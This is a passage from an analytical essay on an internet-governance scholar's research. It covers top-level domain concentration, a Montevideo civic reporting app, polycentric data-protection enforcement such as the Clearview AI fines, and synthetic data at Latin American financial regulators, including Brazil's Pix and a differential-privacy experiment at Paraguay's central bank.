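The market for top-level domains, the last part of an Internet address, raises the same question in a field Aguerre knows from her years with the registries. Her article on consolidation and concentration in this market, "The legacies of long tail", appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2024, and the IGF lists it among her most relevant recent publications. A "long tail" is a large number of small products that together can rival a few best-sellers. One company can run several top-level domains, as Verisign does with .com and .net, and it then sets terms for all of them. The market still looks like a long tail because there are many domains, each with its own registry. Counting owners is therefore a better way to measure how widely power is spread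 than counting registries, which overstates it.

### An app for reporting potholes

Aguerre's other empirical study of the period concerns Por Mi Barrio ("For My Neighbourhood"), a much smaller system that lets residents of Montevideo report problems such as potholes to the city. The civic-technology group DATA based it on FixMyStreet, open-source software from the British organisation mySociety. According to mySociety's *Por Mi Barrio*, two features mattered to DATA. One matches any point on the map with the public authority responsible for it, and the other can place a report directly in that authority's computer system.

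Aguerre studied the project with Carla Bonina of the University of Surrey. Their first report, *Por Mi Barrio* (2018), covered the people involved, the funding and the collaboration with government in Uruguay and Costa Rica. Their later article, *Open government, civic tech and digital platforms in Latin America* (2024), is an in-depth case study of Montevideo alone. They combine research on digital government and platforms with governance theory from political science, and ask how a government can modernise its services with civil-society organisations, an opportunity they consider largely understudied in the region.

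They attribute the collaboration to its context, including years of political history, as well as to the technology. If they are right, the software is easier to copy than the context. LATINNO's *Featured case of the month for my neighborhood* records an identical version in Costa Rica in 2015, and a Chilean foundation developed its own app from the same code, but neither could reproduce Montevideo's politics. A single case cannot show how much that history mattered compared with, say, money or the people involved.

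The app gave a civic group a formal role in a public service and let residents contact the responsible office directly. It probably shifted less power than these changes suggest, because the city still controlled the repair crews and the budget.

In *Privacy governance from a polycentric perspective* (2024), Rotem Medzini and Dmitry Epstein compared how German and Israeli schools chose tools for remote teaching during the pandemic. Official instructions were often contradictory, so teachers and administrators made the rules themselves, including whether pupils had to turn on their cameras. Often one person set the practice for a whole school and so had power over pupils' privacy, though hardly anyone would have thought of that person as a regulator.

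### Who answers for the outcome

Critics can object that "polycentric" is a euphemism for "fragmented" and that it leaves unclear who is accountable. Scholars in the Ostroms' own tradition take these objections seriously. Elinor Ostrom listed local tyrannies and corruption among the possible drawbacks of such systems, and Raymond and Shackelford cite a warning that citizens may not know which authority should fix a bad result.

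Wenlong Li and Dan Yang give the book's clearest example, the case of Clearview AI. This American company collected more than three billion facial images from the Internet without consent and marketed a tool for searching them to police forces. Under European Union law, a company has a single lead regulator only if it has an establishment in the Union. Clearview had no such establishment, so national authorities acted mostly on their own. Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million. Sweden fined its own police about €250,000, Finland imposed no fine, and Hamburg's authority ordered Clearview to delete the mathematical code representing one complainant's face.

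Meta, Facebook's parent company, had a lead regulator in Ireland, but the authorities disagreed over who was in charge. In December 2022 the European board told the Irish commission to open a new investigation into the company. The commission argued in court that the board had no power to order this, and the EU's General Court dismissed its case in January 2025.

Li and Yang want the Union to reform its data-protection law, and they suggest rules for companies that have no establishment there. They base their proposal on a close reading of the law. The word "polycentric" describes the Clearview investigations and the Meta dispute equally well, but it does not help much in choosing a remedy for either.

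The editors heard a sharper version of the objection when they previewed the book at the 2022 forum. According to the IGF transcript, Scholte told the audience that tens of thousands of actors take part in data governance, that no single body will ever sort it out, and that people should relax about the mess. The moderator replied that in a mess the dominant interests are likely to prevail, and that developing countries already have little say in global standards. A researcher from Brazil asked how such countries could cope with fewer resources and less information.

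Scholte conceded that polycentric systems have serious problems of accountability, a risk of capture by special interests, and hierarchies that "need to be exposed and struggled against". The editors agree in their conclusion that the lack of a central regulator does not remove domination.

This is a good answer to the criticism that the concept hides powerful firms and states, since several chapters are about them, but it is a weaker answer on accountability. Someone whose face is in Clearview's database needs an authority that can order its removal, and describing the hierarchy does not provide one. The editors name democratic access, transparency and accountability as subjects for future research. Meanwhile, a government with few specialists has to work out which centres can change a decision and send its specialists to those.

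## Synthetic data and Brazil's Pix payment system, 2024 to 2026

Aguerre's most recent research, on synthetic data, also centers on a shortage of specialists, this time inside financial regulators. Synthetic data are artificial data generated by a model that has learned to reproduce the features of original data. A bank might train such a model on its customer records and use it to produce a table of invented customers. No row would describe a real person, but an analyst could still estimate from the table how many borrowers under 25 have fallen behind on their loans.

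In 2024 Aguerre and three colleagues interviewed financial regulators in Latin America about synthetic data. "Synthetic Dreams, Real Frictions", the essay they published on the website Bot Populi on 3 November 2025, argues that promoters offer synthetic data as a solution to a lack of data, when the region's regulators mostly lack trained people. Her co-authors were Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn, Marc Lenglet of NEOMA Business School and Edemilson Paraná of the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil.

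### How synthetic data work and why banks want them

One way to make synthetic data is to count how many customers fall into each combination of a few characteristics, such as age group and number of loans. Software adds random noise to the counts to hide individual customers, then generates invented customers in the resulting proportions. Another way is to train two neural networks together, one to produce fake records and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The aim is to produce records that the second network can't tell from real ones.

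Privacy is a common reason for using synthetic data. Central banks collect vast amounts of detailed data that secrecy laws stop them from sharing, as Caceres and Moews explain in *Evaluating utility in synthetic banking microdata applications* (2024). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up an expert group that also looked at other uses. The FCA's *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024) covers testing systems, validating models, and adding records to datasets that are too small or biased. *New Money*, a systematic review by Meldrum, Suleiman and colleagues (2025), calls synthetic data promising for finance but points out that earlier research concentrated on text and images.

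### Fictions, frictions and counter-fictions

The Bot Populi essay addresses much bolder claims. It opens with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was asked about privacy investigations and said he was "pretty confident that soon all data will be synthetic data".

Aguerre and her co-authors use "fictions" in two senses. Synthetic records are fictions because people construct them and they carry the assumptions of the model behind them. The word also covers the stories that promoters tell, such as that the data are free of risk or that poorer countries have too few data of their own. "Frictions" are the problems that arise when an institution uses the data, both practical difficulties and doubts about what anyone can learn from them. "Counter-fictions" are alternative accounts that would put accountability, fairness and democratic debate first.

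The double meaning of "fictions" makes the argument look stronger than it is. Invented records can be an accurate guide to real ones, so calling them fictions does not show that they are misleading. Researchers can measure whether they are, but the essay contains no such measurements.

The authors also suggest that the word "synthetic" alarms financiers because synthetic securities contributed to the 2007–08 crisis. They see the Financial Times's preference for the term "computer-generated data" as a sign of this. But Altman says "synthetic data" in the passage they quote, and the FCA used the phrase in the title of its report.

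Their essay studies Pix as infrastructure, using a method called "infrastructural inversion", a term from science and technology studies. It means examining the people, rules and machines that a technology depends on, and checking whether the usual story about the technology fits them. Aguerre's profile at the Universidad Católica del Uruguay places her work between that field and the study of institutions.

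### What happens at Pix

Pix is the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank has run since November 2020. It works at any hour and is free for individuals. *Open-access PIX*, a study of the system's origins, describes the central bank as Pix's creator, operator and regulator. Pix costs merchants far less than credit cards do, so street vendors and neighbourhood shops adopted it. For many Brazilians, it was their first regular contact with the formal financial system.

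In 2024, according to the Bot Populi essay, Pix handled over 6 billion transactions and more than 2 trillion reais a month, or about 200 million transactions a day. The average payment was therefore roughly 330 reais, about 56 US dollars at the essay's exchange rate. Annual totals give a higher average of about 420 reais, based on the consumer organisation Idec's figure of around 26.5 trillion reais for 2024 and the count of around 63 billion transactions in McKinsey's *Brazil’s Financial Evolution*. The essay's transaction count probably comes from late in the year, when people were using Pix more. On either figure, a system run by the central bank records a great deal of ordinary spending.

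The authors contrast this "data deluge" with the "data drought" that institutions in richer countries often see in the Global South. A Pix official told them in late 2024 that the predictive work that needed improving was "already being addressed through real data". Regulators in the region said that shortages of staff and of expertise in machine learning and data science limited them far more than a lack of data did. Waves of retirement and demands for better working conditions had reduced the expertise available at Brazil's central bank. The authors think this has left weaknesses in cybersecurity and fraud detection that synthetic data cannot fix.

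These interviews are the essay's best evidence. They probably come from *Financial Fictions in Synthetic Data Infrastructures*, a conference paper by Campbell-Verduyn, Aguerre and colleagues. It compares Pix, the FCA's expert group, and the dealings of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, with Lucinity, an Icelandic AI company. The paper uses qualitative methods to trace how synthetic data change relations between people and technical systems. Neither the essay nor the paper's abstract gives the number of interviews, the full list of countries or the method of choosing interviewees, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

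The essay also quotes two Brazilian central bankers, Gabriel Galípolo and Otávio Damaso, on connecting Pix to foreign payment systems. Galípolo said that technology was no longer a barrier, and Damaso said that technical problems appear when the parties are not interested. The essay concludes that the region's real bottlenecks are political and organisational. That may be true of connecting payment systems, but the remarks are not evidence about whether analysts have enough data.

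### Whether data are plentiful elsewhere

Pix is a poor guide to the rest of Latin America. According to the essay, it accounted for 15 per cent of the world's instant payments. A country where people mostly pay in cash, or where several private companies each hold part of the records, may have much less payment data to use. Mandirola, in *From Cash to Platforms*, reports that the share of Latin American adults with a bank account rose from 55 to 74 per cent between 2017 and 2021, which still left about a quarter of adults without an account and so with little financial history.

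Data can also exist without reaching the people who need them. Vallarino (2025), in *Data for Inclusion*, used Uruguay's 2021 household survey to simulate what happens when lenders see good repayment records as well as missed payments. In the simulation, wider sharing substantially reduced borrowing costs and narrowed the range of interest rates. Synthetic records would do little for a reliable borrower whom lenders cannot recognise, because lenders need that person's real records. Brazil's open finance rules offer a more direct remedy by allowing customers to consent to sharing their Pix records with other lenders (Innovations for Poverty Action, *From Fragmentation to Inclusion*).

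This evidence weakens the claim that data are abundant, but it supports the paper's more important claim that rules and institutions determine whether data are useful.

Privacy is a harder concern to dismiss, because the problem grows with the amount of data. Payment records can reveal where people shop, whom they support and when they see a doctor. A central bank may have all the data it wants and still be unable to show it to an outside researcher. The essay disputes that synthetic data protects privacy but does not propose an alternative for such a bank.

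### An experiment in Paraguay

Paraguay's central bank is in this position. It collects at least 60 items of information on every financial operation a bank originates, and the law forbids it to disclose anything about a particular customer. Hugo Caceres, who works there, and Ben Moews of the University of Edinburgh tried five ways of generating synthetic data from its records, which came from 21 institutions and covered 2017 to 2023. Three were counting methods and two used neural networks.

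Caceres and Moews required each method to meet a standard called differential privacy. Suppose that D1 and D2 are two versions of a dataset that differ in a single row. For any set S of possible outputs, a method must satisfy:

P(output from D1 is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D2 is in S) + δ

They set ε to 1 and δ to one in ten billion. Adding or removing one row can therefore make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, plus δ. This limits how much an intruder can learn from the synthetic table about whether a given row was in the original.

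They then checked whether the synthetic data could reproduce statistics that a central bank cares about.

| Test | Original data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Index of how much people use financial services | About 3.7 million people | The best method stayed within 0.014 of the true value for every age group and both sexes |
| Interest rates on fixed-term deposits | About 13,000 deposits | With the bank's usual categories, worst-case errors were 5 to 7.5 percentage points for deposits in local currency |
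| Credit-card debt and late payment | About 700,000 cards | The two best methods reproduced changes in debt almost exactly, but changes in late payment less well |

The counting methods generally did better than the neural networks. For men over 75, one network was off by 4.7 on an index whose national value never exceeded 0.69. The deposit test went badly partly because some of the bank's categories contained few or no deposits. Fitting the categories to the data cut the best method's worst error in local-currency rates to about 0.9 points, but the results then covered terms only up to about 1,000 days instead of 5,000. The credit-card data were more useful, showing higher rates of late payment among men and younger people, which the bank's existing publications did not show.

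The experiment also supports much of what Aguerre's interviewees said. Some institutions had reported monthly interest rates instead of annual ones, and others had entered the wrong sex or an impossible age, so Caceres and Moews had to write their own checks to remove these rows. They add that regulators like Paraguay's may lack powerful computers and cannot use public cloud services for confidential records. All of this work takes skilled staff, but Caceres and Moews expect synthetic releases to cost less than running a data portal or answering researchers' requests one by one. Synthetic data might therefore save a short-staffed regulator some labour.

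Bank records contain nothing about people without accounts, so Caceres and Moews had to add those people from other government sources, such as the national identity registry. A model trained only on bank customers' records cannot show how everyone else saves or borrows. This is a better argument against filling the region's data gaps with synthetic data than the abundance of Pix records, because it holds even where data are scarce.

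*Synthetic microdata and central bank data disclosure in Paraguay*, an abstract from November 2025, presents synthetic data as an option for emerging markets, where secure on-site laboratories for researchers are not always feasible.

The Global City's *Unlocking AI Skills in Financial and Professional Services* (London, 2025) reverses the essay's point about skills by recommending a shared pool of synthetic data as a remedy for the shortage of AI specialists. Trainees could practise on realistic records without seeing anyone's account. That might help a central bank train recruits, but it would not keep experienced staff from leaving.

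### Conceded uses and disputed risks

Aguerre and her co-authors accept that synthetic data may have "niche uses" in training fraud-detection systems and stress-testing cybersecurity. Fraud and cybersecurity are the two areas in which they consider Pix vulnerable, so this concession matters more than "niche" suggests. The FCA is already trying something similar. With the Alan Turing Institute and two companies, it created a synthetic dataset on which firms can test their detection of money laundering without using live customer data, according to A-Team Insight's *FCA and Turing Institute Collaborate on Synthetic Data to Advance AML Detection*.

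The essay's warning about privacy has support. In an international competition, a team from a Montreal university and hospital tried to extract private data from synthetic records based on real people. According to LATECE's *Synthetic Data Anonymity*, the team showed that generators need safeguards. Differential privacy, a safeguard the essay does not mention, does not fully solve the problem. In Paraguay, the researchers worked out some categories directly from the real records before the differentially private step began, so the formal guarantee does not cover those choices.

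The paper is also right that a model tends to copy the biases in its source, and a model can add errors of its own. One of the Paraguayan counting methods suppressed small groups, and its results were far worse for people over 75 than for the middle-aged. The FCA's expert group, by contrast, treats synthetic data as a way to reduce bias. A developer can add records for a neglected group, but someone must first notice the neglect and know enough about the group to make the records realistic.

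The essay refers to a "dirty footprint" from energy use but gives no figures. Energy use must vary widely, since drawing rows from a table of counts takes much less computing than training a large neural network. The warning about speculation in decentralised finance is the weakest, because the authors confuse synthetic data with synthetic crypto-assets, which are contracts that track the price of something else and have little in common with synthetic data besides the name.

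The essay calls for counter-fictions but does not work one out in detail. *Governing Synthetic Data in the Financial Sector* (2025), an article in *Finance and Society*, proposes labels, which a regulator could require, that preserve information about a synthetic dataset's context when one organisation passes it to another.

Such rules may soon matter for Pix, which is spreading abroad. The Bot Populi essay reports that a Pix service for Brazilians in Uruguay, and for Uruguayan account holders in Brazil, began in 2025. In March 2026 Banco do Brasil launched one for Brazilians in Argentina, according to the Latin America Advisor (2026). Investigating fraud in such payments may require records from two countries, each with its own secrecy laws. *Harnessing synthetic data to address fraud in cross-border payments* describes an attempt to avoid this problem by generating artificial transactions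 that institutions can share. Central banks that already have plenty of data might want synthetic data for that purpose, if their staff can tell whether the artificial transactions resemble real fraud.
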